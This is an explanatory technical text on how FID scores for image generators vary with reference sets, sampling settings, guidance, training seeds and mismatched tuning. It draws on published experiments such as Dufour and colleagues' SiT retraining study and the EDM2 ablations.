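A dataset's name is not enough to identify the reference statistics. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs. Some papers compare 50,000 generated images with the training set, and others compare 10,000 with the test set. Karras and colleagues use the training set and report an FID of 1.97 for a model that generates without class labels. Real photographs from the training set would score about 8 against the test set. A reader who confused the two protocols would wrongly conclude that the generated images resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than real CIFAR-10 photographs do.

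Smaller mismatches are easier to miss. In the tables of Parmar and colleagues, StyleGAN2 has an FID of 2.83 when compared with 50,000 of the FFHQ photographs and 2.76 when compared with all 70,000, a difference of 2.5 percent. For LSUN's horse pictures, their software offers one reference file made from 50,000 photographs and another from about two million.

Comparing scores on ImageNet is also difficult because researchers crop and shrink its photographs in different ways before training. Karras and colleagues supply two reference files for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, one for their own network and one for their baseline, which Dhariwal and Nichol had trained on slightly different data. Each network's images are compared with the data it was trained on, so neither gets a worse score for closely matching its own version of the dataset.

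The two FIDs are still measured against different reference statistics. Karras and colleagues lowered the older network's FID to 1.55 with a better sampling method, and their own retrained network reached 1.36. Some of that 12 percent gap could come from differences in the data. For a claimed gain of 2 percent, it is safer to train both models on the same copy of the dataset and score them against the same file of reference statistics.

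Many generators take a class label as input, and the evaluator has to choose the labels. With 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, the evaluator can either generate exactly 50 images per class or draw each label at random, so that the count for a class typically differs from 50 by about 7. Uneven counts add noise to the mean and covariance, which raises FID.

The choice of class labels for generated images can change FID even when image quality stays the same. Suppose every cat has the feature value 2, every dog has the value 6, half the real photographs show cats, and the generator is perfect. If it generates 100 images with exactly 50 per class, FID is 0. If the labels are drawn at random, FID averages about 0.04. Random labels are one source of finite-sample bias, so with 50,000 ImageNet images their effect should be well below the total bias of about 0.6. A team can measure the effect by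 scoring the same network with balanced labels and with random ones.

Balanced labels cause a larger error when the real classes are unequal. If 90 percent of the real photographs showed cats, the real values would have mean 2.4 and standard deviation 1.2. A perfect generator given balanced labels would produce values with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so its FID would be 1.6² + 0.8² = 3.2. The labels should follow the proportions in the reference set, and both arms should use the same rule.

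### Sampling steps and guidance

Diffusion and flow models approximate a continuous path from noise to image in a limited number of steps, and fewer steps mean larger errors. For the digit model of She and colleagues, for example, going from 11 steps to 51 cut FID by about three quarters. The method for taking the steps also matters. Karras and colleagues changed the sampling for an older ImageNet network and lowered its FID from 2.07 to 1.55, a 25 percent improvement without retraining.

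Readers should also check whether a paper counts sampling steps or network evaluations. Karras and colleagues recommend 18 steps for CIFAR-10, 40 for faces and 256 for ImageNet. Their method runs the network twice in every step except the last, so these settings take 35, 79 and 511 network evaluations. A team that read "35" as a number of steps would give one side of the comparison almost twice as much computation as the other.

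The guidance scale applies to models that generate images from a label or text prompt. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the label or prompt and one without it, and the program multiplies the difference by the guidance scale. A larger scale produces images that fit the label or prompt more clearly but vary less. FID depends on both properties, so the best scale usually lies between the extremes, and it can differ between networks. GANs have a similar setting called truncation, which avoids extreme random inputs and reduces variety to improve image quality.

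Wu and Summa measured how far such settings move the output of Stable Diffusion 3, using the same prompts and the same sampling seeds before and after each change:

| Change in sampling | FID between the two sets of 100 images |
|---|---|
| Guidance scale from 7.5 to 6.5 | 53.6 |
| Guidance scale from 7.5 to 8.5 | 57.6 |
| Steps from 20 to 15 | 81.3 |
| Steps from 20 to 10 | 108.5 |
| Different method for taking the steps | 330.5 |

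All but the last of these distances are below the 115 that came from changing the seeds alone. With so few images, FID mostly reflects whether the two sets contain matching pictures. The distances are also between two generated sets, so they do not predict how much FID against real photographs would change. They do show that one unit of guidance visibly changes the output, so a paper has to state the guidance scale.

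Comparing two methods at a single shared guidance scale can be unfair. A new loss might affect the images much like slightly stronger guidance. It would then beat the baseline at a low shared scale, but the gain would disappear once the baseline also received more guidance. A better comparison tests both methods at the same list of scales and plots the full curve of FID against scale for each. A team that retrains its networks with different seeds must also decide whether to retune the scale for each seed.

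### An order of checks

One test catches several faults at once. The team runs the reference photographs themselves through the steps it uses for generated images, including saving and resizing, and computes FID against the reference file. The result should be close to 0. On FFHQ, a mismatched resizing function would show up as a score of about 4.4. The test cannot detect differences in sampling or in the number of generated images, so the paper and its code have to answer the remaining questions:

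1. Did both arms use the same number of generated images, and did both report ordinary or both report extrapolated FID?
2. Did both use the same reference file, with the same photographs prepared in the same way?
3. Did the same program resize both sets of images, and did the team save both in the same format?
4. Did both use the same sampling method, number of network evaluations and rule for choosing labels, and did both have the same choice of guidance scales?
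5. Is each printed score a single evaluation, an average or the lowest of several?

A baseline score copied from another paper rarely comes with answers to all five questions, so a gap of a few percent can't be interpreted until the team recomputes the baseline in its own pipeline. Matching the software alone is not enough. When Parmar and colleagues imitated the original program, they got 3.55 ± 0.03 for a StyleGAN2 network trained on images of wild animals, 2 percent above the published score of 3.48.

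Recomputing the baseline's score takes little time compared with training if the trained network is public. Karras and colleagues say that calculating FID takes one to three minutes and generating 50,000 images takes up to several hours, whereas training their ImageNet network took about 13 days on 32 GPUs. If the network is not public, the team has to train the baseline itself or draw no conclusion from a small gap. If the 15.0 in cell 1 came from another paper and the team's own pipeline gives 14.8 for the same network, the gain shrinks from 2.0 percent to 0.7 percent, even before accounting for random variation between training runs.

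## How far a score moves when the same model is trained again

Cell 1 still lacks a figure for the retraining spread. Dufour and colleagues measured this spread most thoroughly, using about 100,000 GPU-hours to train several hundred SiT networks on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. SiT is a family of flow models in four sizes, S, B, L and XL.

### Twenty-five networks from one recipe

In their main experiment, mentioned earlier, Dufour and colleagues trained 25 networks of the second-smallest size, SiT-B/2, for 400,000 steps each. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each network, without guidance. The 250 FIDs have a mean of 34.74 and range from 33.59 to 35.69, a gap of 2.10, or 6 percent, between networks trained with the same recipe.

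The average scores of the 25 networks range from 33.75 to 35.42. Their standard deviation (the retraining spread) is 0.438, which is 1.26 percent of the mean and 3.2 times the resampling spread of 0.137.

Averaging ten scores reduces the sampling noise to about 0.137/√10 = 0.04, which hardly affects the 0.438. If a team trains one network and scores it once, the score varies with both training and sampling, with a combined standard deviation of √(0.438² + 0.137²) ≈ 0.46.

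### Where the spread comes from

To find the source of the spread, Dufour and colleagues trained more groups of 24 or 25 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the data order or only the training noise in each group. In a control group they fixed all three, leaving only small differences in how the hardware carried out the arithmetic.

| What varied between runs | Retraining spread | Share of the full spread |
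|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.438 | 100% |
| Training noise | 0.336 | 77% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 51% |
| Hardware arithmetic only | 0.047 | 11% |

The shares add up to far more than 100 percent, partly because standard deviations cannot be added directly. If the sources are independent and their effects add, the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. But even this calculation gives √(0.336² + 0.294² + 0.221²) ≈ 0.50 for the three sources, 14 percent above the measured 0.438.

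Interactions between the sources could explain the excess. Suppose a particular sequence of training noise is harmful only with particular initial weights. This effect is counted both in the group that varies the noise and in the group that varies the weights, but only once when everything varies.

The excess could also be chance. A standard deviation estimated from 25 networks has a standard error of about 14 percent, which is as large as the excess. Dufour and colleagues also varied the noise and the data order together, and the spread was only 59 percent of the full one, lower than for the noise alone. Adding a source of randomness should not normally reduce the spread, so this result probably depends on which initial weights they fixed, or on the small number of runs. We can conclude that all three sources matter, but not that training noise matters more than initial weights.

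Rounding differences in GPU arithmetic had almost no effect on FID. GPUs working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Over 400,000 steps, this moved the final weights apart by 5 to 6 percent of their overall size, yet the spread in FID was only 0.047. The sampling noise that remains after averaging ten scores could account for most of that spread.

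A team that reruns its code with the same training seed can expect nearly the same FID, and may mistake this for evidence that the method is stable. Publishing the seed helps others reproduce the score but doesn't show whether it is typical.

### Whether good initial weights stay good

Dufour and colleagues tested whether some initial weights are better than others, which would let a team search for good ones once and reuse them. They combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of data order and training noise. They trained a SiT-B/2 network for each of the 150 combinations, two of which failed, and scored each network on about 11 image sets.

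The ten sets of weights had average FIDs between 34.49 and 35.27 across the 15 pairings. Dufour and colleagues call them nearly interchangeable, although the range of 0.78 is 2.2 percent of the FID, slightly more than the gain in cell 1. The ranking of the weights changed a great deal between pairings, with an average correlation of 0.36 between the rankings under two different pairings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The best weights overall came first in only five of the 15 pairings, and the worst came last in eight.

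Good initial weights therefore give a slight advantage, which a different data order can cancel. A team that tries ten sets of initial weights and publishes the best score has mostly found a lucky combination of weights and data order. Starting the baseline and the new method from the same weights does not make a comparison reliable either, because a new loss changes the rest of training and may suit different initial weights.

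### Larger models and longer training

One might expect luck to matter less in larger or better-trained models. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 networks of each SiT size for up to two million steps and scored them every 100,000 steps from 200,000 onwards. Their analysis covers 19 to 25 networks per size:

| Model | Mean FID at 200,000 steps | CoV | Mean FID at 2 million steps | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
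| SiT-S | 71.2 | 1.06% | 41.1 | 0.74% |
| SiT-B | 46.2 | 1.05% | 23.3 | 1.24% |
| SiT-L | 28.9 | 1.48% | 14.8 | 1.72% |
| SiT-XL | 27.5 | 1.61% | 14.5 | 1.42% |

The absolute spread in FID shrinks during training (for example, from 0.44 to 0.20 for SiT-XL). But FID falls by a similar factor, so the coefficient of variation (CoV), the spread divided by the mean, changes little. Over all 76 combinations of model size and training length, the median CoV is 1.30 percent and the range is 0.74 to 2.06 percent.

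The evidence that the CoV persists as models get larger comes from four groups of networks, each measured at 19 points in training, so the 76 measurements are not independent. Among these groups, there is no sign that larger models are more repeatable. At two million steps, SiT-S has the lowest CoV and SiT-L the highest, and the difference is too large to be explained by the number of runs.

The scores in each group are roughly bell-shaped. The best and worst networks in a group score 3.1 to 5.0 standard deviations apart, compared with an expected 3.5 to 3.9 for 19 to 25 draws from a bell curve. The standard deviation is therefore a fair summary of the spread, and the spread doesn't come from a few failed runs.

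Differences between seeds also persist in classifiers. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 500 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Their accuracy stopped improving after about 25 passes through the data, but further training did not narrow the differences between them.

### Lucky seeds that look like faster training

A small difference in FID can correspond to a large difference in training time, because FID falls slowly late in training. For each model size, Dufour and colleagues found how many steps the luckiest network needed to match the FID that the unluckiest reached after two million steps. The luckiest SiT-XL network needed one million, so a paper could present it as training twice as fast. The apparent speed-up was 1.82 times for SiT-L and 1.25 times for SiT-S and SiT-B. A second table in Dufour and colleagues' paper gives slightly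 lower speed-ups for SiT-B (1.18) and SiT-XL (1.82), each because of a difference of one checkpoint, or 100,000 steps.

This comparison uses the best and the worst of about 20 networks, which are usually almost four standard deviations apart. Two networks chosen at random differ by only 1.1 standard deviations on average, so a team that trains one network per method will usually see a smaller false speed-up. But the false speed-up can be nearly as large if the team tries many variants and compares the best one with a baseline that scored badly by chance.

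Picard points out that researchers can search over seeds unintentionally, because they draw new random numbers each time they adjust a model by trial and error. In 10,000 short training runs of the CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy averaged 90.02 percent with a standard deviation of 0.23, but the best run reached 90.83 and the worst 89.01. Picard considers that gap large enough to support a publication at a selective conference.

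A team also cannot reliably pick the winning network early and stop training the others. For the SiT networks, the ranking at 200,000 steps correlated at only 0.39 to 0.61 with the ranking at two million. The correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 by 1.1 million steps, when training was already more than half done.

### Tuning the guidance scale for each network

All of these FIDs come from images generated without guidance, whereas researchers competing for the lowest FID usually tune the guidance scale. Dufour and colleagues therefore searched for the best scale for the 25 main networks, separately for each of the 250 pairs of training and sampling seeds. They started with the interval from 1 (no guidance) to 2, computed FID at two points inside it, and discarded the part between the worse point and the nearer end. They repeated this until the interval was narrower than 0.01, which took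 about 14 FID evaluations per pair.

| | Without guidance | With the best scale for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean FID | 34.74 | 7.42 |
| Retraining spread | 0.438 | 0.050 |
| Resampling spread | 0.137 | 0.027 |
| CoV across networks | 1.26% | 0.67% |

Tuning roughly halved the CoV and also changed which networks looked best. The rankings with and without guidance had a correlation of 0.73, and eight of the 25 networks moved by at least five places. A team that keeps the network with the best FID without guidance may therefore discard the one that would have had the best FID with guidance.

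The guided CoV of 0.67 percent depends on careful tuning. Dufour and colleagues estimate that an error of 0.05 in the guidance scale adds about as much noise as a change of sampling seed. In their learning-rate experiments, which stopped after 100,000 steps, the guided CoV was 1.7 to 2.3 percent at the best learning rates, even though they tuned the guidance in the same way. Researchers who report guided FIDs therefore can't assume a CoV of 0.67 percent without retraining their own model to check.

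### The same networks under other measures

Dufour and colleagues also scored the 25 unguided networks with several other measures. One is FID computed with features from DINOv2, an image network trained without class labels. Two others, precision and recall, rely on neighbouring images in the feature space. Precision measures how realistic the generated images are. A ball around each real image reaches to one of its nearest real neighbours, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated images.

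| Measure | Mean | CoV across networks | Retraining spread divided by resampling spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 34.74 | 1.26% | 3.2 |
| FID with DINOv2 features | 708.6 | 0.86% | 4.8 |
| Precision | 0.485 | 0.67% | 1.1 |
| Recall | 0.314 | 0.39% | 0.28 |

With DINOv2 features, retraining matters even more relative to resampling. For precision, retraining and resampling produce about the same spread. For recall, sampling noise alone could explain the whole difference between networks, so extra image sets are more useful than extra networks. This is because a new sampling seed replaces the generated images and so moves every ball, and many real images then enter or leave the balls together. The result for recall may not hold for other models or training lengths. In the longer runs, the CoV of recall for SiT-B never fell below 1.17 percent.

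Ranking the 25 networks by their average FID gives almost the same order with Inception features as with DINOv2 features (a correlation of 0.99). A network with a lucky score therefore generates images whose statistics are closer to those of the real ones in both feature spaces, so the score is not only due to a quirk of the Inception classifier.

This variation differs from the kind that Jordan (2024) found in classifiers in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers with one recipe and compared their accuracy on two halves of the test set. After long training, the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. The standard deviation of accuracy on the whole test set was 0.15 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of new photographs,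 so most of the variation came from the particular photographs in the test set.

The spread in FID between retrained models remains after averaging over ten fresh sets of 50,000 images, so the lucky SiT network does have a lower FID than the unlucky one. But its score is a poor predictor of what another team will get from the same recipe.

### An interval for a single score

If the CoV of a recipe is known, it gives an error bar for a score from even a single training run. For a mean FID *F* from *N* independently trained networks, the half-width of the 95 percent interval that Dufour and colleagues propose is

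$$\mathrm{CI}_{95} = \frac{1.96 \times \mathrm{CoV} \times F}{\sqrt{N}} \approx \frac{0.0254\,F}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve, and the second form uses their median CoV of 1.30 percent. At an FID of 15, the interval is:

| Networks trained | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.38 |
| 5 | ±0.17 |
| 10 | ±0.12 |
| 25 | ±0.08 |

Dufour and colleagues also offer an online calculator for this arithmetic. They say an interval narrower than ±0.1 at this FID requires at least 25 networks, but by their formula 15 are enough at the median CoV.

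For the baseline in cell 1, the interval runs from 14.62 to 15.38, which includes the new method's 14.7. With one image set per network, the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.20. If the baseline's true average is 15.0, about 7 percent of retrained baseline networks would score 14.7 or lower without any change to the loss. The new method's score would also vary with retraining, so comparing the two requires a wider margin than the interval for one.

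The formula assumes that the team's recipe varies as much as a typical SiT network. The CoV runs from 0.88 percent at the 10th percentile of the 76 combinations to 1.73 percent at the 90th, so the interval for a single network at FID 15 could be from ±0.26 to ±0.51. With a CoV of 0.67 percent, as in the guided experiment, the interval would be ±0.20, and 14.7 would lie outside it.

Dufour and colleagues describe their 1.3 percent as a calibration target for one combination of model, loss, dataset and score, not a universal constant. They used only ImageNet, trained no GANs or text-to-image models, and trained no model larger than SiT-XL or for more than two million steps.

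### GANs, smaller datasets and the Inception Score

Published results for GANs suggest that their FID often varies more. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, introduced BigGAN and trained several versions of it from eight random initialisations each, on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) reports five training runs per recipe for StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-10, with and without ADA, a method that distorts the images shown to the discriminator so that it cannot simply memorise a small dataset. The percentages in this table are the number after the ± divided by the mean:

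| Recipe | Runs | FID | CoV | Inception Score | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, wide network | 8 | 9.54 ± 0.62 | 6.5% | 92.98 ± 4.27 | 4.6% |
| + shared class information | 8 | 9.18 ± 0.13 | 1.4% | 94.94 ± 1.32 | 1.4% |
| + noise fed into several layers | 8 | 8.73 ± 0.45 | 5.2% | 98.76 ± 2.84 | 2.9% |
| + orthogonal regularisation | 8 | 8.51 ± 0.32 | 3.8% | 99.31 ± 2.10 | 2.1% |
| The same, narrower network | 8 | 10.48 ± 0.10 | 1.0% | 86.90 ± 0.61 | 0.7% |
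| StyleGAN2, no class labels | 5 | 8.32 ± 0.09 | 1.1% | 9.21 ± 0.09 | 1.0% |
| + ADA | 5 | 5.33 ± 0.35 | 6.6% | 10.02 ± 0.07 | 0.7% |
| + ADA and tuning | 5 | 2.92 ± 0.05 | 1.7% | 9.83 ± 0.04 | 0.4% |
| StyleGAN2, class labels | 5 | 6.96 ± 0.41 | 5.9% | 9.53 ± 0.06 | 0.6% |
| + ADA | 5 | 3.49 ± 0.17 | 4.9% | 10.24 ± 0.07 | 0.7% |
| + ADA and tuning | 5 | 2.42 ± 0.04 | 1.7% | 10.14 ± 0.09 | 0.9% |

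The FID figures range from 1.0 to 6.6 percent, with a median of 3.8. They are rough, since a standard deviation from eight runs has a standard error of about 27 percent and one from five runs about 35 percent. They are also hard to compare with the SiT results. BigGAN training eventually collapses, at a different step in each run, which may add to the spread. The StyleGAN2 figures use the best score from each run, and the best FID and best Inception Score often come from different snapshots of the network.

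Even so, some differences between recipes are too large to be due to chance. Two versions of BigGAN that differ only in how they handle class information have spreads of 0.62 and 0.13. Adding ADA to StyleGAN2 without class labels lowered the FID by 36 percent but raised the spread from 0.09 to 0.35. A new method can be much less repeatable than its baseline, so measuring only the baseline's spread may not be enough. If the networks in cell 1 were GANs with a CoV of 4 percent, the interval for a single FID of 15 would be about ±1.2, four times the claimed gain.

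On CIFAR-10, the Inception Score varies by 1 percent or less in this table, but that does not make it more sensitive than FID. Adding ADA to StyleGAN2 without class labels improved the Inception Score by only 9 percent, so a 1 percent change is a larger share of that improvement than it would be of the improvement in FID.

Reporting only the best training run can inflate the Inception Score. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) reports 8.80 ± 0.05 on CIFAR-10 for its best run, and 8.56 ± 0.06 over ten runs from different initial weights. The first ± is the usual measure of variation between chunks of one network's images, while the second is reported as a standard deviation across training runs. The paper calls the average "much more meaningful" and says its best run was lucky. That run is 2.8 percent above the average, or four of the reported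 standard deviations. No value in a set of ten can be four standard deviations from the set's mean, so either the best run was not one of the ten or the ±0.06 is really a standard error.

For newer models on small datasets, the evidence comes from only a few runs. *Midpoint Generative Models* (2026) reports FIDs of 2.27, 2.24 and 2.29 for three training seeds on CIFAR-10, and concludes that the method is not very sensitive to the seed. Their CoV is 1.1 percent, close to the SiT figure. But with only three runs, a 95 percent interval for the true CoV extends from 0.6 to 7 percent, so the method could be as variable as the least stable GANs in the table. Some flow models are less repeatable than SiT, such as the small MNIST models of She and colleagues, which have a CoV of 5 to 8 percent over three to five seeds.

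Papers can use "run" to mean a new set of generated images rather than a new training run, so further figures need checking. *Shiva-DiT* (2026), a paper on making diffusion transformers more efficient, reports standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.27 in FID in an appendix section titled "Run-to-Run Variability". These come from generating images again from the same networks with five sampling seeds, so they measure variation from sampling and not from retraining.

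There appear to be no published retraining spreads for large text-to-image models, for ImageNet diffusion models with an FID near 2, or for the Inception Score of diffusion and flow models on ImageNet. Hemmat and colleagues report two ORCA runs with FIDs 3 percent apart, which suggests that retraining could matter for text-to-image models but doesn't establish the size of the spread. A team working in any of these areas has to retrain its own networks to get the figure for cell 1.

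## Checking that architecture, training settings and tuning were matched

Suppose the team in the invented example retrained both arms of cell 1 many times and the new method still had the lower average FID. The team could attribute the gap to the new loss only if nothing else differed between the arms. If they also trained the new networks for longer, the gap would reflect the combined effect of both changes, and running more seeds would not show how much each contributed. This is called *confounding*, when two possible causes change together and their effects can't be separated.

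When a new method was also trained for longer than the baseline, giving the baseline the same extra training helps separate the two effects. Suppose the baseline averages an FID of 15.0, and a new loss with 10 percent more training averages 14.7. If the baseline averages 14.75 with the same extra training, the extra training accounts for 0.25 of the 0.3 gap and the new loss for only 0.05. Testing the new loss at the original training length would complete the comparison, because some losses help only in long runs.

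### Where the two arms usually differ

| Difference | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Larger networks usually reach a lower FID | Columns for parameters or gigaflops in the results table |
| Training length | FID keeps falling slowly late in training | Steps or images seen, including those behind any network the team started from |
| Batch size | For the same number of images, smaller batches mean more weight updates | Hyperparameter appendix; number of GPUs times images per GPU |
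| Learning rate | A rate that suits one method may harm another | Hyperparameter appendix; whether the team searched for it in both arms |
| Weight averaging | Most teams generate images with a running average of the weights, and its length affects FID | "EMA" (exponential moving average) in the appendix or code |
| Augmentation | Distorted training images can stop a network from memorising a small dataset | Data-loading code |
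| Choice of checkpoint | The lowest of many scores is partly luck | Phrases such as "best FID" or "early stopping" |

Some of these effects are much larger than the gains in the invented table. ADA cut StyleGAN2's FID, in some cases by 36 percent or more, and the wider BigGAN network scored 19 percent lower than the narrower one. Dufour and colleagues found that, late in training, 200,000 to 500,000 extra steps bring a gain at least as large as a lead of two retraining spreads.

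Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019) report in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* that even for ResNet, a popular family of architectures, papers often omit important details such as the order of the layers, the number of filters and the points where the network enlarges or shrinks the image. They also found mismatches between papers and their published code. If the configuration files for both sides of a comparison are public, comparing them line by line is the most reliable check.

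### How much architecture and training settings can change FID

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, turned an EDM diffusion model into its successor, EDM2, in six steps. They trained one network after each step, on 2.1 billion images from ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, and scored it without guidance. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above:

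| Configuration | Main change | FID | Change from the row above | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | EDM baseline | 8.00 | | 295.9 |
| B | Retuned settings, new weighting of the loss, fewer attention layers | 7.24 | −9.5% | 291.8 |
| C | Simplified architecture | 6.96 | −3.9% | 277.8 |
| D | Learned layers that keep signals at a constant size | 3.75 | −46% | 277.8 |
| E | Weights held at a constant size, decaying learning rate | 3.02 | −19% | 277.8 |
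| F | Fewer and weaker normalisation layers | 2.71 | −10% | 280.2 |
| G | Remaining operations rescaled | 2.56 | −5.5% | 280.2 |

FID fell by 68 percent although the network became slightly smaller, so a larger network can't explain the drop. The smallest step is almost twice the gain in cell 1, but with only one network per row, it is also the least certain. If these networks had a CoV of 1.3 percent, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of 1.8 percent. The step from B to C would then be about two standard deviations, and the step from C to D about 25.

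Row B shows how much a baseline can gain from tuning. The settings in row A came from a model that worked directly on pixels, whereas this one worked on compressed versions of the images. Karras and colleagues therefore halved the batch size, doubled the learning rate, made the optimiser react faster, retuned the weight averaging and trained more on the noise levels that mattered most. They also removed some attention layers and reweighted the loss. FID fell by 9.5 percent, almost five times the gain in cell 1. If they had skipped this row and compared their final design with row A, they would have credited the design with the gain from tuning as well. Row B combines tuning with a new loss weighting, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

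The change in batch size also makes "the same training length" ambiguous. Both networks saw 2.1 billion images, but row B's network had about 1.05 million weight updates and row A's had about 0.52 million.

The larger EDM2 models give a rough idea of how much a mismatch in size matters. Going from 280 to 498 million parameters lowered FID from 2.56 to 2.25. If each 1 percent increase in parameters lowers FID by the same percentage between those sizes, 9 percent more parameters would be enough for a 2 percent gain. The larger model also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the two models differ in more than size.

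### Matching the tuning instead of the value

Using the same settings for both models can make a comparison unfair. In row D, Karras and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0100 because the new design used larger weights. At the old rate, the new design would have trained too slowly, and the comparison would have favoured the baseline.

Weight averaging has the same problem. Karras and colleagues developed a way to choose the width of the averaging window after training, by combining averages saved during the run. The best width was 9 percent of the training run for configuration B and 13 percent for G. When they varied how soon the learning rate starts to decay in configuration G and kept the window at 13 percent, FID rose by as much as 72 percent. When they chose the window anew for each run, FID stayed within 10 percent of the best over a more than fivefold range of the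 decay setting. Comparing two decay schedules with the same averaging window could therefore show a large difference that mostly reflects the averaging.

Guidance also changes the best averaging length, to about 2 percent at a guidance scale of 1.4. Karras and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen averaging explains part of the large gap between guided and unguided scores in some earlier papers.

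Dufour and colleagues tested how precisely a team can choose a learning rate. They trained about 400 SiT networks for 100,000 steps each, using all four sizes, ten learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005, and ten training seeds for each combination of size and rate. They set the rates through µP, a parameterisation that should keep the best learning rate the same at every width. When they tuned the guidance scale for each network, FID was lowest at a rate of 0.00023 or 0.0003, depending on the size. The neighbouring rates, about 1.3 times higher or lower, gave average scores within the range of scores across seeds at the best rate. They therefore describe the optimum as a window in which the highest rate is 1.7 times the lowest.

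Averages can still differ when the ranges overlap. In an appendix, they resampled the seeds to see how often each rate came out best. For the three smaller sizes, a single rate came out best 83 to 97 percent of the time. For SiT-XL, three neighbouring rates came out best 51, 28 and 21 percent of the time. Ten seeds per rate are therefore often enough to tell neighbouring rates apart, but a team that trains one network at each rate will often pick a worse rate whose network happened to score well.

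The sweep also shows that a team should tune on the score it plans to report. FID without guidance kept improving up to the highest rate, where three of the ten SiT-S runs and one of the ten SiT-XL runs failed. For SiT-B and SiT-L, guided FID was 7.7 to 11.5 percent worse at that rate than at the best rate for guided FID.

### A baseline with the same extra training

New methods often start from a published network and train it further, which gives them more training than the baseline. Liu, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Variational Trajectory Optimization of Anisotropic Diffusion Schedules*, dealt with this directly. Their method learns separate noise schedules for different parts of the image signal, such as coarse structure and fine detail, whereas ordinary diffusion models add noise equally to all of them. They started from the public EDM networks and trained on another 1.2 million images.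 On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, they also gave EDM itself the same number of extra images, once with EDM's own settings and once with theirs:

| Network | FID with 8 or 9 network evaluations per image | FID with 118 or 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Published EDM | 35.32 | 2.276 |
| EDM with extra training, EDM's settings | 35.39 | 2.278 |
| EDM with extra training, the new method's settings | 35.35 | 2.276 |
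| One learned schedule per class | 8.42 | 2.296 |
| Separate learned schedules within each class | 8.37 | 2.239 |

The extra images made almost no difference to EDM, so they do not explain the gains. In the fourth row, a single learned schedule per class achieved nearly all of the improvement with few evaluations, so separate schedules for different parts of the signal contributed little there. The new method also uses a modified sampler, which may account for some of the improvement.

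With many evaluations, separate schedules lowered FID by 0.037, or 1.6 percent, compared with EDM. Liu and colleagues describe the controls as within "run-to-run variance", but they calculated their standard deviations from three image sets generated by one network and did not repeat the training with new seeds. These standard deviations are about 0.03 to 0.04 for these scores, so the gain is only about as large as one standard deviation. The control rules out extra images as an explanation for the gain, but it could still be due to chance.

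The control matched the number of training images but not computing time. On one GPU, the extra training took about 5 hours for EDM and 35 for the new method. In 35 hours, EDM could have trained on about 8 million images. Its flat result after 1.2 million suggests that the longer training would not have helped much, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They also ran the controls only on ImageNet, arguing that EDM was even closer to its limit on the smaller datasets.

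### Seven GAN losses with equal tuning

Lucic and colleagues made the classic comparison with equal tuning in 2017, when researchers were rapidly proposing new GAN losses. They compared seven GANs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity faces). All seven used the same generator architecture, and all but BEGAN used the same discriminator architecture. BEGAN needed a different type of discriminator, which they built to a similar size.

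For each loss and dataset, they followed the same procedure:

1. Draw 100 random combinations of settings from wide ranges. The learning rate, for example, could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.01.
2. Train one network with each combination.
3. Compute FID every five passes through the data, using 10,000 generated images and 10,000 test images, and keep the lowest score of each run.
4. Take the combination with the lowest FID and train it 50 more times with new seeds.
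5. Report the mean and standard deviation of those 50 runs, leaving out outliers.

The whole study would take about 6.85 years on a single GPU. These were the results:

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM GAN (the original loss) | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| NS GAN (its common variant) | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
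| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

The ranking depends heavily on the dataset. WGAN GP, which adds a penalty on steep discriminator slopes to the WGAN loss, is the best on CelebA (faces) and the worst on MNIST (handwritten digits). BEGAN is second on two datasets and fifth or sixth on the others. Each mean is over 50 runs, so differences between random seeds can't explain reversals this large. A paper that tested WGAN GP on only CelebA or only MNIST would have reported a clear success or a failure, respectively.

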